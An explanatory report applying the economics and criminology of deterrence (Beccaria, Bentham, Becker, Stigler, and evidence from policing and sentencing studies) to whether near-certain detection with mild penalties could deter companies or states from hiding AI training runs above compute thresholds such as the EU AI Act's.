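# Certainty versus severity of punishment in deterring AI governance violations

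## What do certainty and severity of punishment mean for AI rules?

Deterrence depends mainly on the certainty of punishment, meaning how likely it is, and its severity, meaning how harsh it is. Economists and criminologists have long asked which deters people more, and the same question arises for rules on AI development. Suppose the law requires companies to declare any AI model whose training uses more than a fixed amount of computation. A company plans to train a model that exceeds this threshold and considers not declaring it.

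A company may prefer to stay silent because a declaration brings safety tests, paperwork and questions from officials, and may reveal to rivals how far along the company is. But if it stays silent, it risks being found out and penalized. An authority that wants the company to declare can make discovery more likely, through inspections, measurements or mathematical proofs of what the company's chips have been doing. Or it can do little to improve detection and instead threaten a penalty so harsh that even a small chance of it is frightening. The choice matters well beyond this one company, because a harsh threat requires a body strong enough to carry it out, and few bodies are strong enough to punish a very large firm or a state.

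### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feeds in text or other data, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is the run's training compute, which regulators count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a run, obtain a licence for it, or not carry it out.

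The European Union's AI Act contains such a threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (FLOP). The Commission defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The Austrian regulator RTR put Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold then cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold.

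Under Article 52 of the Act, in the text the European Commission published as of 27 July 2026, a provider has two weeks to declare a model, starting when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline is early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that, under the Commission's explicit guidance, notification may therefore be due before training is complete. This planning also means that a developer who fails to declare a run of this size has probably done so deliberately.

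The European rule allows a provider to carry out the training run but requires it to report the run. When it notifies, the provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The rule applies only to companies that place models on the Union market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it sells. The rule would still seem not to cover a model kept off the market altogether.

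Proposals for international rules go further. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notification before granting access. The board adds that this could grow into a licensing system. In any of these regimes, a training run is undeclared if it is above the threshold and its operator hides it from those entitled to know about it.

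Some rules count training operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do, mostly because its maker has to book the chips before there is a model to test. Heim (2024) argues in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early in a model's life, and can be verified by outsiders. The UN board adds that large runs need large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, that chips cannot be copied like files, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

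Heim calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "very imperfect". Both would use a compute threshold to trigger scrutiny, and better measures to decide what a developer may do. The declaration is therefore important, because a regulator cannot scrutinise a training run it doesn't know about.

### Certainty, severity and celerity

Three terms for comparing punishments go back to Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist who published a treatise against the cruelty of European criminal law in 1764, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who turned its ideas into rules a few decades later. Certainty is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, severity is the size of the loss the sanction imposes, and celerity is how soon the sanction follows the violation.

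Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that "crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment". He argued that people fear a small evil that is sure to come, but discount a greater one that they hope to escape, especially when they have seen others escape it. He thought a punishment works if it outweighs the good that the offender expects from the crime, taking into account how certain the punishment is and the loss of the expected gain. He called any severity beyond that superfluous "and therefore tyrannical".

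Beccaria also thought that harshness makes punishment less effective. An offender who already faces a terrible penalty has little reason not to commit more crimes to escape it. People also get used to cruelty, and after a hundred years of it, breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. Finally, legislators eventually soften laws that are too savage, or people stop enforcing them and offenders go free.

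Bentham's first rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* is that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, where profit means any advantage that tempts the offender, not only money. He adds that the less certain a punishment is, the larger it must be. *The Rationale of Punishment*, also by Bentham, gives an example in which a crime brings in £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two. A £10 penalty then weighs on the offender's mind only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the penalty has to be £20 to match the profit.

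In symbols, let G be the gain from the violation, p the certainty of a sanction and S its severity. The product p × S is the expected sanction, and a violator who calculates as Bentham supposed will hold back when

p × S > G, or equivalently S > G / p.

If an offence gains £10 and has a one-in-ten chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed £100 to deter it. If the chance is 99 in 100, a little over £10.10 is enough. Bentham considered the limiting case, in which punishment is certain. If punishment only took away the proceeds of a crime, but always did so, he thought nobody would commit such crimes, because the offender would have gone to the trouble and borne the shame for nothing. Most of the hope people place in near-certain detection rests on this limiting case.

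In this formula, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has exactly the same effect as doubling its severity, S. Gary Becker built the modern economic theory of crime on such calculations in 1968. Beccaria went further than the formula does, claiming that certainty makes a stronger impression than severity. That is a claim about how people respond to risk, so only observation can show whether he was right.

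Beccaria and Bentham largely agreed on celerity, the speed of punishment. Beccaria argued that a short interval links crime and punishment in the mind, so that the punishment seems the unavoidable effect of the crime. Bentham agreed that delay weakens the impression, and he saw that it also gives the offender more chances to escape, which usually makes a slow punishment less certain. Later theorists have given celerity much less attention. The criminologist Daniel Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that this is because celerity is hard to measure and its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person who faces prison may reasonably want to get it over with. Speed matters for another reason with a training run, because a response that arrives before the run ends can stop the developer from getting the model at all, though this is interruption rather than punishment.

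### The steps inside "certainty"

Certainty looks like one probability but is a product of several. In criminal justice, Nagin points out, it combines the probability of arrest, the probability of conviction given arrest, and so on down the line. He sees no reason why a one per cent improvement at one stage should deter as much as the same improvement at another. For an undeclared training run there are at least four stages:

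- **Detection.** Somebody notices that a large run has taken place, or is under way, which nobody declared. The clue might be a data centre's power use, a gap in its records or an employee who talks.
- **Attribution.** Somebody establishes whose run it was. Developers can rent capacity in other countries, as the UN board observes, so the owner of the building may not be the party that broke the rule.
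- **A formal finding.** A body with the authority to do so decides that the run broke a rule that applied to this developer. There is room for argument here over whether the computation really passed the threshold, or whether the law reached the developer in the first place.
- **Sanction.** Somebody with the power to impose a penalty actually imposes it.

A sanction can be uncertain even when almost every violation is detected, because the later stages of enforcement can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that detection succeeds 99 times in 100, attribution then succeeds with probability 0.9, a formal finding follows with probability 0.8, and a sanction follows the finding with probability 0.7. The certainty of a sanction is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about one half, so the penalty has to be twice the gain, as in Bentham's example.

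"Certainty of detection" therefore needs its own name, and research on crime gives a second reason to treat it separately. After reviewing the evidence, Nagin refined Beccaria's principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. Part of his explanation is that an arrest does harm by itself. Friends and family disapprove, and the person may lose social and economic standing, whatever a court later decides. If discovery harmed an AI company in a similar way, for example because customers or senior researchers left, detection would deter somewhat even where the official process stalled.

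### The argument for mild sanctions

Cryptographic verification, which applies at the first of the four stages, is meant to let a developer prove a statement about its computing, such as that no run in a given data centre passed the threshold, while keeping its data, code and model secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer's hardware produces cryptographic commitments (sealed fingerprints of the data it used), and the two sides later check the real data against these in a secure data centre that both oversee. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the most secret, since it reveals only that the statement is true.

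These methods apply to monitored facilities, which are data centres that the verifier knows about and that agreed measurements or proofs cover. The verifier needs other methods to find hidden facilities, because facilities it does not know about supply no fingerprints to check.

The proposal can now be set out as an argument.

1. Likely detection deters more than harsh penalties do.
2. This holds for AI developers and states, and not only for the individual offenders whom criminologists study.
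3. Verifiers can make the detection of undeclared training runs near-certain.
4. Detection leads to sanctions, and leads to them soon enough.
5. A mild sanction, meaning a limited and reversible loss such as a fine, extra inspections or a suspended licence, exceeds the gain from cheating.
6. Many separate states, firms and other bodies will impose such sanctions, none of them decisive alone.

An AI regime therefore does not need one actor, or a few, with the power to compel everyone else by seizure, shutdown, sabotage or military action.

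Premises 3 and 4 together imply that p is close to one, and premise 5 is Bentham's first rule applied to that case. If all three held exactly, the arithmetic would be enough to deter any violator who calculates, and premises 1 and 2 would add little. Those two premises matter because detection will presumably be somewhat less than certain, and because real decision-makers may not weigh risks according to the formula. Bentham expected the formula to fit some offenders better than others. He thought that everyone calculates to some degree, and that people calculate most when they are motivated by money.

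Premise 5 depends on how much the hidden model is worth to its owner. The model might give its owner a few months' lead over a competitor. At the other extreme, Harack mentions the possibility that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could give the state that controls it a decisive and permanent military advantage.

He names that danger alongside a permanent loss of human control over such systems, and says that nobody knows how likely either is. For people who take both seriously, fear of unsafe AI is a reason to want rules that bind every developer, including governments, and some means of enforcing them. But where detection is poor, penalties must be enormous by Bentham's arithmetic, and only a very powerful actor can credibly threaten a major state or its leading companies with them. An actor that can shut down everybody else's data centres could also keep its own running,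 so guarding against one danger could bring about the other.

If the six premises hold, penalties can be small, so many different bodies can impose them and none needs the power to ruin a violator. Certainty of detection would come partly from cryptography. An inspectorate could also get close to certain detection by looking at everything, but it would then hold the secrets of every company and country it inspected, which is itself a form of concentrated power. The UN board expects resistance to verification from actors who see it as a threat to their security or an intrusion into their domestic affairs. A cryptographic proof that reveals only whether a developer kept to the rule would give inspectors much less to misuse.

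## What does Becker's model say about trading severity for certainty?

In Bentham's inequality, certainty and severity are interchangeable, since halving one and doubling the other leaves their product unchanged. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, built an economic theory of law enforcement on that trade. He asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how hard it should punish them or, put another way, how many offenders should go unpunished. In his model, mild penalties look sufficient when detection is near-certain. But for most kinds of offender, he favored almost the opposite policy of huge fines and rare detection, because it is cheap.

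### The offender's choice

Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He thought offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it fits an undeclared training run fairly well. He also denied that the theory requires people to have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly.

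The value that an offender expects from a violation, called its expected utility, is

EU = p U(Y + g − f) + (1 − p) U(Y + g)

where

- p is the certainty of a sanction;
- Y is the wealth the offender would have after obeying the rule;
- g is the gain from the violation (Bentham's profit, written G earlier);
- f is the penalty, converted into money if it is something other than a fine (the severity, written S earlier);
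- U is the utility function, which turns an amount of wealth into the value that the offender places on it.

The first term covers the case in which the sanction is imposed, and the second covers the case in which it isn't. Becker included the gain in Y. *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2016) separates the two, which makes it easier to see the gain that the penalty has to outweigh.

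An offender who obeys has U(Y), so the violation is worthwhile if EU is larger than U(Y). The simplest case is a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome. For such an offender U is a straight line, and amounts of money can stand in for utilities. The penalty then deters if

p (Y + g − f) + (1 − p)(Y + g) ≤ Y

The left side simplifies to Y + g − p f. Subtracting Y from both sides leaves g − p f ≤ 0, so

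p f ≥ g, or equivalently f ≥ g / p.

A risk-neutral offender is indifferent when the expected penalty exactly equals the gain from the offense, and this report treats that case as deterrence. For such an offender, Becker's model therefore yields Bentham's rule.

Now suppose a developer gains $1 billion by hiding a training run.

| Certainty of a sanction (p) | Multiplier (1/p) | Smallest sufficient penalty (g/p) |
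|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | $20 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | $2 billion |
| 0.95 | about 1.05 | about $1.05 billion |
| 1 | 1 | $1 billion |

Certain punishment removes the multiplier 1/p from the fine needed to deter a violation, but the fine must still be at least the gain g. If hiding the run gains a developer $1 billion and the fine is only $100 million, the developer still comes out $900 million ahead, even if the authority catches and fines every violator. Mendes and McDonald similarly point out in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* that if the prison sentence is zero, the expected punishment is zero too, however likely arrest and conviction are.

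The table also shows that raising the chance of a sanction reduces the necessary penalty most when that chance is low. Raising it from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the penalty by $18 billion, while raising it from 95 to 100 per cent cuts it by only about $50 million. On this arithmetic, a verifier doesn't need perfect detection. Catching and penalising half of all violators would bring the necessary penalty down to twice the gain, and any further improvement would lower it by at most g.

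The gain, g, is whatever the offender gets beyond what it would have gained by complying, so it depends on the rule. If the rule only requires a declaration, the company could have trained the same model lawfully, and g is the value of secrecy and of avoiding tests and delays. If the rule forbids the training run, g is the model's full value to its owner. A duty to declare therefore has a much lower floor than a ban.

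### When certainty deters more than severity

So far, only the product p × f has mattered. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts thought otherwise. He cited the British lawyer Lord Shawcross, who wrote in 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and remarked that none of the prominent theories of crime helped explain why. His own model offers an explanation, though an odd one.

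A fair comparison of certainty and severity raises each by the same proportion. Mungan and Klick start with an offender who faces a 50 per cent chance of a $500 fine, for an expected fine of $250. Raising the certainty by a fifth gives a 60 per cent chance of a $500 fine, while raising the severity by a fifth gives a 50 per cent chance of a $600 fine. The expected fine is $300 in both cases, so a risk-neutral offender finds the two increases equally bad.

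The two options differ in how widely their outcomes spread. The $600 fine is larger but less likely, and its variance (the standard measure of spread) is 90,000, against 60,000 for the $500 fine. A risk-averse person, who dislikes spread, would prefer to face the more likely $500 fine, so the larger fine deters them more. Someone who enjoys risk would prefer to face the $600 fine, so the increase in certainty deters them more.

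Becker proved the general result. Write W for Y + g, the wealth of a violator who escapes.

1. If p rises by one per cent, expected utility falls by one per cent of p × [U(W) − U(W − f)], because the offender loses the difference between escaping and paying slightly more often.
2. If f rises by one per cent, expected utility falls by one per cent of p × f × U′(W − f). Here U′(W − f) is the value of one more dollar to a violator who has already paid the penalty.
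3. Dividing both by p × f shows that certainty deters more exactly when

[U(W) − U(W − f)] / f > U′(W − f)

The left side is the average value of the dollars the penalty takes. The right side is the value of the last dollar it takes. A risk-averse offender values a dollar more as they get poorer, so the right side is larger and severity deters more. An offender who prefers risk values a dollar less as they get poorer, so the left side is larger and certainty deters more. For a risk-neutral offender, the two sides are equal.

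Becker concluded that if Shawcross and the others were right, offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. But the economist Gordon Tullock, quoted in Mendes (2004), *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. Mendes agrees with Tullock and suspects that certainty appears to matter more than severity in crime statistics partly because of how researchers set up their equations.

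The first premise of the argument for mild sanctions is that likely detection deters more than harsh penalties do. Becker's basic model supports this premise only if AI developers like risk. If a developer weighs only average outcomes, greater certainty helps a verifier only by raising the expected penalty, p × f. A cautious developer would fear a small chance of a ruinous penalty more than a near-certain fine with the same expected value.

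### Impatience, stigma and lost gains

Economists usually find that people are risk-averse about money, so Becker's result would make criminals unusual in preferring risk. Mungan and Klick find that implication disturbing and list several reasons why a risk-averse person might still respond more to certainty than to severity.

One of these is impatience. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, show that offenders who value gains less the longer they must wait for them can respond more to certainty than to severity, even if they are averse to risk. Their later article gives the example of a thief who buries $100 of loot and, if he is caught, must wait until he leaves prison to dig it up. The sentence is 25 years, the chance of prison is 25 per cent, and he discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. A dollar in 25 years is worth about 9 cents to him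 today, so the crime is worth $77.31. Doubling the chance of prison lowers that to $54.62, a drop of 29 per cent. Doubling the sentence instead lowers it only to $75.21, a drop of about 3 per cent, because the thief already places little value on money he must wait 25 years to get.

Impatience can also make a person appear to love risk. Suppose someone who barely cares about the distant future must choose between a certain year in prison and an even chance of two years or none. The second year hardly matters to them, so they see the gamble as a 50% chance of a punishment only slightly worse than the certain one. They take the gamble, even though they may dislike gambling with money.

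How far this applies to an AI company depends on the sanction. Impatience doesn't weaken the effect of a fine due at once. A suspended licence is more like a prison sentence, because its severity depends on how long it lasts. A company that thinks the next year will decide the competition will care much more about losing that year than about losing the one after, so doubling the length of a suspension would deter it less than doubling the chance of one.

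Stigma is another reason to favour certainty over severity. If conviction brings a fixed loss of reputation, σ, on top of the penalty, the expected loss is p × (f + σ). Raising p by a tenth raises the whole expected loss by a tenth, while raising f by a tenth raises it by less, because σ stays the same. In one of Mungan and Klick's examples, a risk-neutral person prefers an even chance of a week in jail to a certain day in jail if the stigma of conviction is worse than five days in jail. This is Nagin's point about arrest in economic terms, and it applies to AI companies in the same way.

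The last of these explanations bears directly on the floor g. In Becker's formula the offender keeps the gain even after paying the penalty. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, consider offenders who lose the gain when the authorities catch them. More certainty then does two things, raising the expected fine and lowering the expected gain, whereas a bigger fine does only the first. For a risk-neutral offender, the fine needed on top of forfeiture is

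f ≥ g (1 − p) / p

With a gain of $1 billion and a certainty of 0.95, an authority that can take back the gain needs to add a fine of only about $53 million. The floor on the total penalty is still g/p, since the violator loses both the gain g and the fine f. A trained model is harder to take back than a stolen car, because its owner may have copied it, sold its output or learned from it how to build the next one.

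Theory alone can't show how offenders actually behave. Mungan and Klick also note that it can identify possibilities, but only evidence can show which of them are real.

### Why Becker favoured high fines and rare detection

If deterrence were the only aim, Becker wrote, a society could raise the probability of conviction close to one, set punishments above the gain, and reduce offences almost at will. That is the plan for AI rules in a single sentence. He objected to it because of the cost. He wanted to minimise a total social loss, which he wrote as

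L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b p f O

where O is the number of offences. The first term is the net damage that they do. The second is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p. The third is the loss from the punishments themselves, with b standing for the cost to society of each dollar of harm to the offender. For a fine, b is roughly zero, because what one party pays another receives. For prison it is more than one, since the public pays for the guards and the buildings as well.

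If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the probability of conviction (p) and doubling the fine (f) leaves the expected fine unchanged. The number of offences and the damage therefore stay the same, but policing costs less. Society can repeat this change, so Becker concluded that the loss is smallest when p is arbitrarily close to zero and f is high enough to maintain the expected fine. The case is stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because a rare, severe fine deters them more than a likelier, smaller one with the same expected value. Becker generally gets moderate values for both p and f only if offenders prefer risk.

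In the billion-dollar example, this would mean sanctioning one hidden run in a hundred and fining its owner $100 billion. Becker thought the same logic explained why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and punished them severely, which was the kind of justice Beccaria had attacked. Police, judges and juries cost money, while harsh sentences for the few who were tried seemed to cost nothing extra, so there was steady political pressure to rely on severity rather than catch more offenders.

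The conclusion rests on certainty being expensive and severity being cheap. AI verification might make certainty less expensive. Becker noted that any given level of enforcement costs less as technology improves, citing fingerprinting, wiretapping, computer control and lie-detecting. He also showed that when raising p becomes more expensive, the best policy has a lower p and a higher f that only partly offsets the lower p. Cheaper detection should have the opposite effect, so good cryptographic proofs would shift even Becker's optimum towards more certainty, somewhat milder penalties and fewer violations.

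The harm an offence does also matters. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, agreed that societies do not enforce their laws completely because of the cost. He thought that few crimes by sane people would escape a sufficiently tenacious pursuit, but that only crimes of enormous importance would justify the expense. A hidden training run that might produce a dangerous system could be such a crime. Becker's analysis allows for this, because he corrected Bentham's rule that the less certain a punishment is, the harsher it should be. The rule holds if something outside the legislator's control fixes either certainty or severity. When the state can choose both, more damaging offences often call for more of both. So a society might reasonably want both near-certain detection of dangerous training runs and stiff penalties.

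Severity has a low social cost only when the punishment is a fine. Shutting down a data centre hurts its customers as well as its owner, and military action has a far higher social cost, so b is well above zero for the heavier forms of coercion. Becker's total also omits the danger posed by any body powerful enough to collect $100 billion from an unwilling company or state, and that danger rises with f rather than with p.

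### Limits on harsh penalties

Later economists found several reasons to stop short of Becker's extreme, beginning with the offender's wealth. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, so Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, describe the highest possible fine as one equal to a person's entire wealth. If a developer has assets of $10 billion and gains $1 billion from a hidden run, no fine, however large, can deter the run once the chance of a sanction falls below one in ten. Mungan and Klick give the example of someone with $10,000, for whom a fine of $20,000 is no worse than one of $10,000, though doubling the chance of a $10,000 fine may be much worse.

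Polinsky and Shavell find that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than what the richest people own, and may be less than what most people own. One explanation is that poor offenders aren't deterred by raising fines beyond what they can pay, so a society that has them must detect violations fairly often. It then has less need of extreme fines for the rich.

The wealth limit can also keep a certain fine from deterring a violation. A small company might expect a hidden model to be worth more than everything else it owns. The floor g is then more than the company can pay, so the authority would have to take away the model, stop the run in time or find a penalty other than money.

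Risk aversion is also a reason for moderate punishment, although Becker used it to argue for harshness. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), in a passage that Mungan and Klick quote, counts the burden of bearing risk as a loss to society. A fine is then more than a transfer of money, because the people exposed to it also suffer from the uncertainty. The more risk-averse they are, the better it is to use lower fines and more frequent detection, even though enforcement then costs more. Mungan and Klick also report the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's reply that a higher fine can reduce the burden of risk by deterring more people, since those who obey face no fine. That reply is stronger for rules that nobody should break, which presumably include a rule about dangerous training runs.

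But it assumes that the authority never punishes anyone by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give mistakes a section of their own, and a small change to the risk-neutral formula shows why they matter. Let q be the chance that a developer who obeys the rule gets a penalty anyway. Obeying now costs q × f on average, and breaking the rule costs p × f, so the penalty deters only if

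(p − q) f ≥ g

Suppose q is one in 100 and the gain is again $1 billion. If the certainty of a sanction is 5 per cent, the penalty must rise from $20 billion to $25 billion, and every honest developer faces an expected loss of $250 million. If it is 95 per cent, the penalty rises only from about $1.05 billion to $1.06 billion, and the honest developer's expected loss is under $11 million. Honest companies would accept the second regime much more readily. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of certainty, since a more thorough verifier may also raise more false alarms.

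Stigler made a similar argument about criminal courts. The police could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people they charged and convicted. But convicting innocent people costs money, reduces public confidence, and encourages crime by weakening the protection people get from obeying the law. Like Beccaria, Becker saw that very harsh penalties may go unenforced because judges and juries refuse to convict. Severity then lowers certainty, or at least makes it more expensive, so the two can no longer be traded freely.

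Stigler's best-known objection develops Beccaria's point that an offender who already faces a terrible penalty has little reason to stop. Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the extra penalty that discourages an offender from doing something worse. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he wrote, the thief may as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that would lose everything for a run slightly above the compute threshold may as well make the run ten times larger, or deceive the inspectors. Expected penalties therefore have to rise with expected gains, so that a developer never expects to gain more, after penalties, from a larger violation than from a smaller one.

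Becker also noted that repetition raises the risk of conviction. The chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction per offence. If p is 5 per cent, the total passes one half at the fourteenth offence. Criminals therefore have a strong incentive to offend rarely and for very large sums. A single enormous training run is this kind of offence, so a verifier who expects to catch a cheat over several attempts may get only one chance.

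Penalties can rise with the size of the violation only up to the offender's wealth. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might be considering three possible violations, worth $100 million, $1 billion and $5 billion to it. If the chance of a sanction is one in ten, the penalties must be $1 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion to offset those gains. The second would take everything the developer owns, and it could not pay the third in full, so a developer that had decided on the middle violation would face no additional loss by committing the largest one instead. If the chance is 95 per cent, penalties of about $105 million, $1.05 billion and $5.3 billion are enough, and the developer could pay any of them.

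## Does likely detection deter people more than harsh punishment?

For ordinary crime, likely detection mostly deters people more than harsh punishment does, if "detection" means only getting caught. In Becker's model, either certainty or severity can deter more, depending on how offenders feel about risk, so answering the question takes evidence. Criminologists and economists have gathered plenty since 1968 from police patrols, sentencing laws and probation courts. Crime falls fairly reliably when getting caught becomes more likely, but responds much less to longer prison sentences, at least where sentences are already long.

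### Nagin's narrower principle

Beccaria held that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Nagin narrowed this principle, crediting deterrence to "the certainty of apprehension, and not the severity of the ensuing legal consequence", because researchers have almost exclusively studied the chance of getting caught. He says the evidence does not show whether laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest deter crime.

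This supports, almost word for word, the first premise of the argument for mild sanctions, which is that likely detection deters more than harsh penalties. It gives no reason to think that a more reliable tribunal or a more automatic fine would also deter violations. They might, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do.

The US National Institute of Justice, a research agency that advises policymakers, summarised Nagin's 2013 review in bolder terms. Its *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says that the certainty of being caught deters people, "not the fear of being punished". It adds that there is no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely strengthens deterrence. This lack of evidence is a gap in the research and doesn't show that conviction makes no difference. People presumably dislike being caught because of what follows, such as prison or their families' reaction,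 so arrest would soon deter them much less if nothing followed it.

### Problems with the early statistics

Researchers first tested Becker's theory by comparing places. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) describes the standard method of the 1960s and 1970s, which compared each American state's crime rate with the certainty and severity of its punishment. Researchers measured certainty as prison admissions divided by reported crimes, and severity as the median time prisoners served. States with higher certainty consistently had less crime, while severity generally showed no systematic connection with crime rates.

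Economists express such results as elasticities. An elasticity of −0.7 means that when the certainty of punishment rises by one per cent, crime falls by 0.7 per cent. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, reports a survey of 20 such studies from several countries. The median of its 118 estimates for certainty was about −0.7, and the median for severity was about −0.4. On those figures, more severe punishment also deters crime, but less than more certain punishment does.

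Durlauf and Nagin don't trust these early studies, for two reasons. The first is that crime affects punishment as well as the other way round. A crime wave can overwhelm the police and courts, so that a smaller share of offenders goes to prison. A researcher who sees high crime alongside a low certainty of punishment therefore cannot tell which caused the other.

The other reason is that careless counting of crimes can by itself make certainty look like a deterrent. Suppose two states each have 1,000 burglaries a year and send 100 burglars to prison, but police in the first record every burglary while police in the second record only half. The second state then appears to have half as much crime and twice the certainty of punishment (20 per cent instead of 10), although the two states are identical in both respects. This happens because the number of recorded crimes is the numerator of the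 crime rate and the denominator of the certainty of punishment.

A second wave of studies, in the 1990s, related crime to the number of prisoners per head. Durlauf and Nagin think these studies are of little use for understanding deterrence either. The number of prisoners depends on both the certainty and the length of imprisonment, and imprisonment can reduce crime without deterring anyone, because a burglar in prison can't burgle houses.

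### Police numbers and patrols

Nagin puts more weight on cases where the number of police changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed less.

The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok used terror alerts in Washington, D.C., in the same way. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the national alert level rose from "elevated" to "high" and fell back four times. According to anecdotal reports, police presence around the National Mall grew by half during the high alerts. Nagin reports that recorded crime fell by a statistically significant amount on those days. Studies of police cutbacks after scandals or budget crises in Cincinnati, New Jersey and Oregon all found that crime or dangerous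 behaviour increased.

These episodes show that police matter, but they cover few serious crimes, so they leave the size of the effect uncertain. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, used a much larger sample of 242 American cities from 1960 to 2010. They suspected that similar earlier studies had found small effects because the police figures were wrong. The FBI's data, for instance, listed 28,614 officers in New York in 2003, while the department's own records listed 36,700. They compared the FBI's counts with a separate census survey to estimate how much such errors distorted the results, and concluded that earlier regressions had understated the effect of police by a factor of four or five.

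"Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?" (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018) estimates the elasticity of murder with respect to police numbers at −0.67, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to −1.15. A city that hired 10 per cent more officers should therefore have roughly 7 per cent fewer murders, though the true figure could be as low as 2 or as high as 11. The paper also estimates that each extra dollar spent on police in 2010 would have saved victims about $1.63. Earlier studies based on natural experiments found elasticities between about −0.1 and −1, depending on the crime.

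None of these figures is an elasticity with respect to the certainty of punishment. Nobody knows how much a ten per cent increase in officers raises a murderer's chance of arrest, and police also prevent crime by taking active offenders off the streets.

Experiments with police patrols test more directly whether likely detection deters crime. Crime is concentrated in a few places, and in Minneapolis 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of these hot spots. Total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with hot spots that kept their usual patrols. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. Crime did not simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some of the studies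 it fell there as well.

Nagin explains these results by distinguishing two police roles. As sentinels, police stand where a crime might happen, and a would-be robber who sees them gives up the attempt. As apprehension agents, they pursue someone who has already committed a crime. He thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels. There is little strong evidence that pursuit deters crime, and faster responses to calls and better detective work don't seem to raise the chance of an arrest much.

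Monitoring declared data centres would be sentinel work, because a developer would know before starting a run that someone was measuring what the chips did. Tracing a model back to a secret facility a year later would be detective work. Criminology has good evidence that sentinels deter crime but little evidence that detectives do, mainly because detectives seldom raise the odds of an arrest.

### Longer sentences

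Testing the effect of severity requires comparing people who face a harsher penalty with similar people who don't. California's 1994 "three strikes" law made this possible. Someone with two convictions for listed serious or violent felonies (two "strikes") faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had stood trial for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two strikes, which Helland and Tabarrok attributed to the threat of the longer sentence. They also found that keeping people in prison for 25 years probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

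Lee and McCrary tested whether the threat of adult punishment deters young offenders when they turn 18. In Florida, as in most states, offenders move at that age from the juvenile courts to the adult courts, where punishment is markedly more likely and more severe. If young people fear punishment, offending should drop abruptly at 18. Lee and McCrary followed individual crime histories and found only a tiny drop, which was nowhere near statistically significant.

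One explanation might be that teenagers don't know the law changes for them at the age of majority. Randi Hjalmarsson checked this with a national survey of young people. When young men reached that age, they raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she still found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

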